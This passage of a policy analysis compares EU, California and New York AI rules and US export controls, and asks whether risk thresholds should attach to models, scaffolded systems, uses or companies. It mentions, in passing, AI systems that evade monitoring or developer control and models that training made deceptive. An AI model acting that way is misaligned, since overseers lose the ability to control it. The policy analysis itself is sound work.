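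According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires testers to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that match both the abilities of likely misusers and the way the provider expects people to use the model. Examples include adapting scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and computing budgets. In the notation V(h, m, s), the provider has to choose an s that a real attacker could assemble. A test in a minimal scaffold would probably not meet the requirement if much better scaffolds were freely available.

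The Code requires less on human-model teams. Every provider has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation is by definition an effect on people. For weapons, the Code lists human uplift studies as one example of a suitable method, alongside question sets and red teaming, so a developer can test the model without recruiting novices.

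Under the Code, providers commit to monitoring after release and to running lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by date, user access, computing at the time of use or new *affordances* (what the model can reach and act on). Their criteria for accepting a risk must also include a safety margin for future gains in capability. The Code uses all three remedies for scaffolds that improve after release (good elicitation, retesting and a margin), but lets providers set most of the numbers.

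### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that changes someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is again compute, and the modification has to use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. For a common type of language model, the guidelines' estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A third of that is 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

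| Change by another company | Compute for the change | Above a third? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | No, about 13,000 times too small |
| Further training on 14 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| Adding a scaffold | None | No |

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In this example, that is 24 times lower than the threshold that applies when the figure is known, so a company could become a provider because the original developer kept the figure secret.

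The Commission chose a third because it expects that much training to change a model's risks in ways the original provider couldn't foresee. It accepts that few modifications are that large now. But compute is a poor guide to how much the risk changes, since a short training run that removes a model's refusals could matter far more to an attacker than a long one that teaches it Finnish.

A regulator seems unlikely to succeed in arguing that a scaffold meets the underlying test by significantly changing a model's capabilities. The guidelines explain the test entirely in terms of further training, and a scaffold doesn't change the weights. But the guidelines aren't binding, and Sun and colleagues note that it is still unclear who counts as a provider because the Act doesn't clearly define an AI model.

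### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, people or companies that have "trained, or initiated the training of" a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but is not a frontier model in California.

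A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the framework must cover the developer's internal use of frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report that includes the results of its risk assessments.

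The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things, and they involve different units:

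- Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The unit is a human-model team.
- Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight. The unit is a scaffolded system.
- Evade the control of its developer or user. The unit is again a scaffolded system.

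Oddly, under the cyber wording, an agent's unattended break-in to a hospital network would count if it did enough damage, but the same attack might not count if a hacker closely directed the agent. The law is clearer about people's use of models in biology than in cybersecurity.

Two exclusions in SB 53's definition of the risk also affect what an assessment measures. Information from a model doesn't count if people can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so the baseline is what people could learn without foundation models. Harm from a model "in combination with other software" doesn't count if the model did not materially contribute to it. This implies that such harm counts when the model did contribute materially, so the definition covers scaffolded systems. However, SB 53 doesn't specify which scaffolds to test.

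The statute defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "machine-based system", which could be read broadly enough to include a scaffold. But that reading doesn't extend the duties to anyone else, because a frontier developer must still have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

New York's RAISE Act now largely follows California's law. The original bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, but the final version adopts California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version keeps a $500 million revenue test. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* lists cyberattacks, bioweapon development and large-scale damage to infrastructure among the harms the act targets.

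New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That phrase describes where the model is, and the duties fall on a person who has trained a frontier model, even if the model is running inside another firm's agent. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking power under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it may be able to clarify what developers must test.

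On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Such an order doesn't repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have overridden either statute by early December 2026.

### How OpenAI turns the duties into assessments

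OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It assigns responsibility for complying with SB 53 to OpenAI OpCo LLC and responsibility for complying with the EU Code to OpenAI Ireland Limited.

OpenAI merges the two laws' definitions, using "systemic risk" for both systemic risks in the EU and catastrophic risks in California. It includes California's $1 billion figure, and a figure of more than 50 deaths, although the California definition also counts serious injuries. It then divides each risk into tiers, whose wording involves several units:

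| Risk | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Novices working with the model | Expert working with the model, or a scaffolded system with laboratory equipment |
| Cyberattacks | Small organisations working with the model, or a scaffolded system | Scaffolded system |
| Loss of control | Scaffolded system that can evade monitoring | Scaffolded system that outperforms top experts and evades monitoring |

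Most of the weapons and cyber wording comes from the voluntary Preparedness Framework, but the mention of small organisations is an addition. This addition gives testers a more specific attacker to recruit or simulate.

OpenAI assesses a new model against these tiers much as it does under the voluntary policy, using automated proxy tests backed by expert red teaming and outside evaluations. A tier that concerns novices may therefore again be assessed with tests that include no novices. If the model has reached a tier, OpenAI considers whether its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, with a margin for uncertainty.

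OpenAI considers many manipulation risks easier to address by monitoring how people use a released model than by testing the model beforehand. This is reasonable for influence campaigns, whose effects depend on the audience and the means of distribution, but the main evidence then arrives only after release.

For models subject to the EU Act, OpenAI will update its risk report if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples of such reasons include further training, a serious incident, and a change in the model's use or "integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increases risk. OpenAI would therefore have to reconsider a model after building a much better scaffold for it. Another company's scaffold is not among the examples, though it could qualify as a change in use if OpenAI found out about it. OpenAI also decides every six months whether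 its most capable models need an updated report.

### A firm that adds a scaffold

Suppose a security firm with 30 staff builds an agent scaffold around the model trained with 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The model alone breaks into none of ten test networks, but with the scaffold it breaks into seven. The firm did not train the model or any other, and it sells the agent to professional testers in the EU, California and New York. Booz Allen's test with an attack harness showed that a jump of this kind is realistic.

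| Law | The model's developer | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Must assess the model, including foreseeable scaffolds | No model duties; system duties from December 2027 if the agent is high-risk |
| SB 53 | Must assess foreseeable catastrophic risks, if its revenue is above $500 million | No duty |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California, from January 2027 | No duty |

In the EU, the developer remains the provider of the model, and the firm becomes the provider of a system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the same division, in which duties for the model stay with its developer, while the agent's provider has to obtain documentation and manage the model's known limits. But if the developer has clearly ruled out distribution in the EU and the firm brings the model there anyway, the firm counts as the model's provider and takes on the duties for systemic risk.

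Whether the agent is high-risk depends on its purpose. If the firm sells it only for testing networks, it probably falls outside the eight listed areas, so the firm wouldn't have to do the Act's risk assessment for high-risk systems. If the firm instead sold a general office agent and excluded no uses, that agent probably would be high-risk under the draft guidelines, even if it were useless for hacking. The classification works for harms that depend on the setting, such as an unfair exam grade, but it is a poor way to find dangerous capabilities.

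Under the July 2026 amendment, when a firm's changes make a system high-risk, the original provider must give the firm technical documentation, disclose known failures and allow access for testing, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The amendment also doesn't help if the firm's changes add a dangerous capability but the intended use isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

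The firm has no duty under the California or New York law because it has never trained a frontier model. Higher revenue wouldn't change that, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained one. The scaffold also doesn't seem to require a new report from the developer, which hasn't released a new or modified model.

All three laws therefore leave a gap, but its size depends on what the developer could have foreseen. If the scaffold combines public tools with ordinary retries and note-keeping, the developer should have tested something similar before release, at least under the EU Code. If the scaffold contains the firm's own expertise in attacking networks, the developer may have had no way to anticipate the result. Gardhouse and colleagues write that some risks from agents arise only once a model is inside a particular architecture with particular tools. The developer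 has the duty to assess the model even though the firm is the one that knows what the combination can do.

Monitoring can narrow the gap when the firm accesses the model through the developer's servers, because the developer may notice the attacks. It helps much less when the firm has downloaded the weights. Criminal law applies to anyone who misuses the agent, but it doesn't require the firm to measure the danger before selling the agent.

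The gap is largest for smaller models. If the firm had started with a model trained on 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the model would be below every threshold for assessing severe risks. Unless the Commission designated the model, neither its developer nor the firm would have to test whether it could break into seven networks, even though the agent would be just as dangerous.

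## How export controls define what is dangerous

The security firm that sells an attack agent has no duty to assess severe risks, because it never trained a model. Export-control law has dealt with comparable cases for decades, such as a circuit board that may be harmless until someone links it to others, or an engineer who helps a foreign weapons programme without carrying anything across a border.

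*Dual-use* export controls apply to goods, software and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. About forty countries agree on common lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement and write them into their own laws. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

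Export control law already uses several units of analysis. A single entry, 4E001, covers know-how for making computers above a certain speed, for making boards that reach that speed by combining processors, and for developing software that breaks into computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reprinted this entry next to a new one, 4E091, for AI models.

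### The 2025 control on model weights

Entry 4E091 would have been the first export control on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. It covered the weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, the figure that California and New York also use. The Bureau considered training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and allowed for better measures later.

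The rule set out how to count the operations used in training. Running each token of training data through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to change the weights takes another four, which gives the factor of 6 in the usual formula for training compute. The count includes fine-tuning but not collecting and sorting the data.

A model could also cross the line because of another model that generated its training data. If one model had generated unpublished data used for more than 10% of the training, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it too. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text from a closed model that took 8 × 10^25 to train. The total is at least 1.2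 × 10^26, so the entry covers the new model even though its own training was below the line.

Scaffolds did not affect whether an export needed a licence under this entry. If the security firm had shipped its agent to a client in Brazil with the weights included, it would have needed a licence for the weights, which took 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train. The scaffold would have made no difference, even though it raises the agent's score from zero networks to seven.

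The entry excluded all published weights, as well as modified versions of a published model if the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations (2 × 10^25 in the rule's introduction) or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 2.4 × 10^26 operations, a company could add up to 6 × 10^25, though removing a model's refusals can take far less.

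Closed models less powerful than the best published one were also exempt, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. Power was again measured by training compute, so if matching the best published model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 needed no licence. The exemption put a marginal-risk baseline into law. It had the usual weakness of such baselines, since each stronger open release raised the amount of compute that other developers could use without a licence. The Bureau judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

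Exporters needed permission to send any other weights above the threshold abroad, and the Bureau would normally have refused it for destinations outside 18 partner countries. The Bureau was this strict because a model's weights are easy to copy, so a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model can do.

The control never had much practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the announcement was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the old rule, because cases can be brought for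 up to five years. The Bureau removed the entry on 19 November 2026.

### Controls on remote computing since November 2026

The replacement controls chips instead of models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which calls AI "super intelligence", requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre supplying a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their parent companies, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by renting chips in third countries.

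"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). A chip with 4,800 units is fast enough for the strictest chip controls, and the threshold equals 2,500 of these chips, or fewer faster ones. Data centres count together if their owner networks them to work as one. Three linked sites that each supply 5 million units to a Chinese company are therefore over the threshold, although each is well under it alone.

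A copy of the regulations from August 2026 on CustomsMobile shows that, under the 2025 rule, approved data centres could not train a model covered by 4E091 for most foreign companies without permission, but could rent out chips for running models. The new rule covers both training and running models, with an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed.

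Computing power at the time of use is part of s in V(h, m, s). The US has therefore moved from controlling models to controlling computing power, which both models and scaffolded systems need, without assessing what either can do. The threshold suits national AI programmes but is far too high to affect a small group of attackers, given that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy cost $168.

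Providers can still let foreign customers use most hosted software without an export licence. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which the Bureau concluded that supplying computing power over the cloud is not subject to its regulations. The Bureau has taken a similar view of software on a US server, provided that foreign users can't download it and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled know-how. The November rule only narrows that position, so ordinary access to a model through its developer's programming interface (API) is probably still not an export.

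### "Specially designed", step by step

Many list entries cover a component only if it is "specially designed" for a listed purpose. The US Export Administration Regulations define the term broadly, then list exceptions.

1. Check that the list entry uses the term. If it doesn't, the definition is irrelevant.
2. Ask whether the item's development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the listed performance or function. If so, the definition catches it.
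3. Otherwise, ask whether it is a part, accessory or piece of software for use in or with a listed product. If so, the definition catches it too.
4. See whether an exception releases it. There are six, and one is enough.

The exceptions release a part or piece of software if:

- the government has formally classified it as outside the control;
- it is a simple fastener, such as a screw or washer;
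- it is equivalent to something already used in an unlisted product;
- its makers developed it for both listed and unlisted products;
- its makers developed it for general use, with no particular product in mind;
- its makers developed it only for unlisted products.

The last three require documents from the time of development. Two identical parts can therefore have different legal statuses because their makers had different plans, and no test of the parts would show the difference.

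Suppose a future list covered certain powerful models and any scaffold specially designed for them. The security firm's scaffold is software for use with a listed model, so the definition would catch it at the third step. But most scaffolds let the user switch models. If the firm's design notes showed that it also intended the scaffold for smaller, unlisted models, the fourth exception would release it. Booz Allen's attack harness and all four frameworks in the university competition worked with more than one model, so this exception could release most of the scaffolds that matter.

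### Adding up processors

The computer controls come closer to judging a combination. In 2006, the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which the Wassenaar countries had agreed on the year before:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of high-precision calculations per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which work on many numbers at once, and 0.3 for other processors. The result is in Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT).

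A board with eight vector processors, each with a speed of 0.5, has an APP of 8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 3.6 WT, far below the 24 WT limit in entry 4E001. But the entry also covers know-how for making boards "specially designed" or modified to combine processors so that their total APP exceeds the limit. Seven of these boards reach 25.2 WT, so know-how for a board designed to link up with six others is on the list.

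A similar rule for scaffolds would have the advantage of judging the firm's software by what the whole agent can do, but it would be harder to apply. As the university competition showed, the gains from a better model and a better scaffold can't simply be added together like processor speeds, which anyone can total from a data sheet.

A regulator could replace the sum with a test. It might run each scaffold with a named model on ten standard networks, and control any scaffold designed to help the model break into at least five. This could work until the named model improved enough for ordinary coding agents to pass too, as Claude Code did with RAND's challenges. The regulator would then have to control everyday software, raise the limit, or rely on the scaffold's intended purpose and ignore equally capable products.

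Regulators have also had to raise limits for computers, including in the 2016 rule reproduced in vLex's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*, but they could leave a hardware limit in place for years. A limit on scaffolds might need revising several times a year, because the cyber time horizon that AISI measures is doubling in 4.7 months or less.

APP also excludes processors connected only by an ordinary network or software. That exclusion would rule out all scaffolds, since a scaffold connects its parts by software. The linked data centres in the November 2026 rule are a more useful precedent, though they too involve a quantity that is easy to add up.

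#### Keys that unlock a function

A manufacturer can sell a device with its encryption switched off, which keeps the device off the export control list, and supply a separate key that switches the encryption on. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the key, under the name "cryptographic activation token", because it turns an unlisted item into a listed one.

The nearest equivalent to the key in AI is a login that gives a customer a model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same model with different safeguards, so permission to use Mythos works much like a key. A scaffold is a weaker match because its maker usually has to run tests to find out what it adds, while the device's manufacturer built the encryption and knows exactly what the key unlocks.

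### Software built for intrusion

In 2013, the Wassenaar countries agreed on controls aimed at companies selling surveillance software to repressive governments. The controls defined *intrusion software* as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside.

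The countries listed the products used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, as well as the know-how for developing it. They did not list the software itself, so someone who travels with an infected phone is not exporting a listed item.

Security researchers objected when the US proposed to adopt these controls in 2015. An attacker needs to know how a flaw works, but so does the company that has to fix it. A researcher who emailed an explanation to a software maker abroad, or showed it to a foreign colleague in the same office, might have needed a licence, and the flaw would have gone unfixed while the application was pending. The proposal could also have restricted the tools of professional testers, who generate and deliver real attacks to find out whether a client's defences work.

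The US did not adopt the proposal, and it asked the other countries to renegotiate. In 2017, they narrowed the wording on tools and exempted know-how shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The US brought the controls into force in March 2022, with a further exception that allows many cybersecurity exports without an individual licence.

The two exemptions depend on why someone shares the information and with whom. A researcher can send a description of an exploit to the software's maker, but may need a licence to sell the same description to a foreign broker. This is a sensible answer to the researchers' objections, but testing what the exploit can do would no longer be enough to determine its legal status.

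The controls predate AI agents, so applying them to a general model with a cyber scaffold takes some interpretation:

| Item | Probably on the list? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | No | Its developer didn't design it specially to create intrusion software |
| General coding agent | No | The same |
| Exploit that the agent writes | No | The list leaves out finished intrusion software, though it covers know-how for developing it |
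| Model fine-tuned to write exploits | Arguably | Someone has modified it to create intrusion software |
| Scaffold built to create and deliver exploits and control infected machines | Yes | This is the purpose the entry describes |

On this reading, the set-up that led to Astra's Critical rating may have contained nothing on the intrusion-software list. Astra ran in Codex, a general coding agent, with common research tools such as debuggers, which the definition of intrusion software excludes. The security firm's purpose-built scaffold is probably on the list. Export law therefore probably covers a firm that the AI statutes miss, but it may not cover the more capable system, because that system was built for general use.

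### Knowledge, assistance and purpose

Export law also covers what people tell and show each other. In this law, *technology* means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. If an engineer in California explains listed technology to a foreign colleague, this counts as an export to the colleague's home country. Entry 4E091 would have applied this principle to model weights, but it exempted employees of companies based in the US or a partner country. Without that exemption, AI companies might have needed licences for many of their own researchers.

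The encryption rules go further. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, someone who uses US technology while helping to build certain encryption products has released that technology and may need permission, even if the encryption method is public.

Other rules apply even when no listed item or information is transferred. GAO notes that Congress has authorised the president to regulate certain high-risk activities of US persons as well as exports. Under the resulting regulations, an American who installs a freely downloadable model for a foreign biological weapons programme needs a licence for that help, even though the model itself does not require one.

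The State Department's separate rules for military items cover *defence services*, which include helping or training foreigners to design, make, repair or operate weapons. Such help needs approval even if it relies entirely on public information. California's SB 53, by contrast, makes an exception for information available elsewhere.

*Catch-all* rules depend on what an item will be used for or who will receive it. An exporter needs a licence to send even an ordinary laptop abroad if it knows the recipient will use it to develop biological weapons. "Knowing" includes being aware that this use is highly probable, and a court can infer knowledge if the exporter deliberately avoided the facts. Other catch-all rules cover named organisations and certain military users.

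The US has already applied this approach to AI. In May 2025, the Bureau issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, which Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that access to such computing power can be a warning sign, and that a supplier then has to resolve the concern or get a licence.

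These rules come closest to treating a human-model team as the unit of assessment, because they cover what a person contributes as well as the equipment. But they don't require anyone to measure uplift. An engineer who helps a weapons programme breaks the law even if her advice is useless. This lets the authorities act before an attack succeeds, but the rules don't set a level of capability that an assessor could test for.

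How the rules apply is less clear when the help comes from a model. A US company is a US person, but it may not know that a foreign weapons programme is among its millions of users. If its monitoring finds one, the company can no longer claim ignorance. Lawyers could still argue over whether automated answers count as support when no employee is involved.

### Matching the legal devices to units

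| Legal device | What it covers | Closest unit in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control on weights (4E091, now removed) | A trained model above a compute line | Model |
| Chip and remote-access controls | Computing power for training or use | An input to a model or scaffolded system |
| "Specially designed" | A component, judged by its design history | Scaffold |
| Aggregation of processors | A component, judged by the performance of the whole | Scaffolded system |
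| Activation token | A key that turns an unlisted item into a listed one | Login or add-on that removes safeguards |
| Intrusion-software controls | Tools built to create, deliver or operate such software | Scaffold built for attacks |
| Technology and its release | Know-how passed to a foreign person | The skill of a team member |
| Support by US persons, defence services | Help given by a person or company | Human-model team |
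| Catch-all rules | Any item, if the purpose or recipient is dangerous | Organisation |

### Where the analogy fails

Export control works best for objects that are hard to make and slow to move. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter is a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send abroad at one gigabit per second. The sender keeps the original, and the recipient can make more copies. A scaffold is far smaller, and its maker may post it online. US controls generally don't cover published software, just as 4E091 didn't cover published weights, so releasing a scaffold to everyone often needs no licence even when a narrower release would.

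A rule that tried to close this gap could face constitutional objections. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections anyway.

Hosted access gives the user the capability without moving the item. The 2025 rule deliberately allowed this, placing no new restrictions on API access, because it aimed to control where the weights were stored. That is reasonable if the worry is theft, since a developer can monitor its users and cut them off, but it does little about a user who gets harmful help unnoticed. The November 2026 rule deals with remote access to chips, but it applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't appear to cover a US data centre whose chips never left the country.

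A general-purpose model also has no single purpose for the law to judge. As encryption spread into everyday products, the export controls on it needed exceptions. One note to the main entry exempts ten groups of items, including smart cards, banking equipment and cordless phones. The Bureau also had to explain that an exercise bike with a built-in web browser is not controlled if the browser does all the encrypting and is itself exempt. Checking each part separately works for the bike, but it would miss an agent that can break into a network only when someone combines an unlisted model with an unlisted scaffold.

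Finally, a machine tool's precision is known when it is sold, while a model's capability can rise for months afterwards. Entry 4E091 took account of further training but not of better scaffolds. The November 2026 rule does cover some changes after a sale. A data centre that starts supplying large amounts of computing to a Chinese company needs a licence at that point, even if the original export was legal. The operator can comply because it chooses its customers. But when a stranger publishes a better scaffold, the model's developer may not know about it, and the stranger may never have tested it with that model.

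## Deciding what a threshold should attach to

Export lists have attached controls to model weights, chips, attack tools and help from people. Drafters of an AI threshold have a similar choice, with four main options: the model, the scaffolded system, people using AI in a particular setting, and the company. Their choice determines who the rule covers, but it doesn't have to determine what those covered test afterwards.

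A good trigger should track harm and be measurable before release. Companies shouldn't be able to avoid it by splitting a model, product or business into parts. It should bind someone who can act on the danger, and it should keep working as scaffolds improve.

### The case for models

A developer has the weights before anyone else does, and can retrain the model, restrict who uses it or decide not to release it. Testing the model before release also saves work, because one set of results is useful for thousands of later products. The argument for attaching a threshold to the model is strongest when the developer plans to publish the weights, since nobody can recall the copies.

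Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, call for strong oversight and reporting requirements for the most advanced AI. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor with a more modest claim: some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, so it is a mistake to rule out either in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions to their own position, such as AI-made child sexual abuse material, which is harmful regardless of what anyone does with it.

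Training compute became the usual trigger for practical reasons. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that for a given type of model it correlates strongly with capability. A high threshold also exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that large training runs need scarce chips and energy, so regulators could see who was preparing one and roughly predict the result.

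That correlation has weakened. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could outperform many leading models in maths and coding by working longer on each question. It almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes other ways to stay under a compute threshold, such as training a small model on a large one's outputs. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects to the whole approach, because governments wanted to limit harmful effects but wrote rules about inputs.

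Compute is also becoming harder to count. When a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, the developer has to know whether to count the repeated part twice. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a covered model that invents a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the compute threshold. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently, and every answer gives developers something to work around.

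A threshold applied to each model separately can also miss capabilities that are split across models. A developer could run hundreds of small models in parallel, none of them near the threshold, or pair a capable agent that lacks dangerous biology knowledge with a weaker model that has it.

Dangerous capability itself could be the trigger, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for it. There is some evidence for this. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic argued its old policy had created such an incentive, because declaring that a higher threshold had been reached would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. This incentive seems a better argument for having outsiders run the tests than for giving up capability triggers.

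### The case for scaffolded systems

In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most safety questions can't be answered without a context. Most of what a bioterrorist would ask a model concerns ordinary biology, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all help with bioengineering. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners, for example, can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it.

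Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that company frameworks make the model *secure*, meaning that it stays within limits its developer wrote, but don't make the system *safe*, which would mean that society tolerates the risk from the whole arrangement. A gun locked in a cabinet is secure, but whether people get shot depends on laws, training and the habits of gun owners.

Singhal is right that developers set their own limits, but he describes their frameworks too narrowly. Several thresholds in those frameworks concern people or tool-using systems, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical because of what it did with tools. Singhal also accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can lower real risk.

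The best argument against attaching a threshold to systems is that nobody can test every system before release, because most of them don't exist yet. A developer can test its model in the best scaffolds available, but not in those that other people will write later.

It is also hard to determine who is responsible. One company may supply the model, another the scaffold and several others the tools, and the user may be the first to combine them. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that companies supplying tools to agents often count as neither model providers nor system providers under the EU's AI Act. An aggregation rule like the one for processors would help only if someone tested the combination.

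### The case for people and their settings

Even the model and scaffold together may not determine what happens. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. An improved version did much better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. This is an anecdote about a vending machine, but a test at Anthropic would have been a poor guide to how the system performed at the *Journal*.

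The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses Hurricane Katrina to argue that making a model safer may leave most of the harm in place. After the levees failed, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths, and better levees did not fix those problems. The essay recommends that policymakers start from a harm, map the people, organisations and technology that produce it, and then choose where to intervene. Companies that deploy AI would assess their own use cases.

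Attaching the threshold to the use case comes closest to tracking harm, and it suits a hospital or an employer. It works badly for deliberate attacks, because a criminal gang won't assess its own use case. Some dangers also originate before a model is put to use. If training has made the model deceptive, its users will usually have no way to tell.

Rules about use can also apply broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025 that would have required risk plans for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a small business might have needed a plan before advertising a job on social media. A better-drafted bill could avoid that result, but legislators would still have to predict which uses matter.

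### The case for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. They compare AI developers with banks rather than drugmakers, because AI developers keep changing their models, safeguards and staff. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next.

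A company-level rule can cover dangers that no model test would find, such as a saboteur on the staff or the theft of a secret training method. It also removes the need to define a "new model". The company could report at fixed intervals on everything it is training, storing or running, and again before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. The same legal duty would apply whether the company called that decision a release, an update or a new scaffold.

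*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also treats the company as the most important level of analysis. An auditor who examines only the best-known product may miss an internal model with broader permissions. Even a correct finding about that product can become outdated when someone changes a filter or connects a tool. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a company may protect its public service well but its model weights poorly. The paper isn't independent support for Ball and Ramakrishnan, since both are among its many authors, although it states that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

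A company might try to stay under the spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have tests for when to treat companies under common control as one. Only five to ten American firms were at the frontier when Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote, so it would be fairly obvious if one of them tried this.

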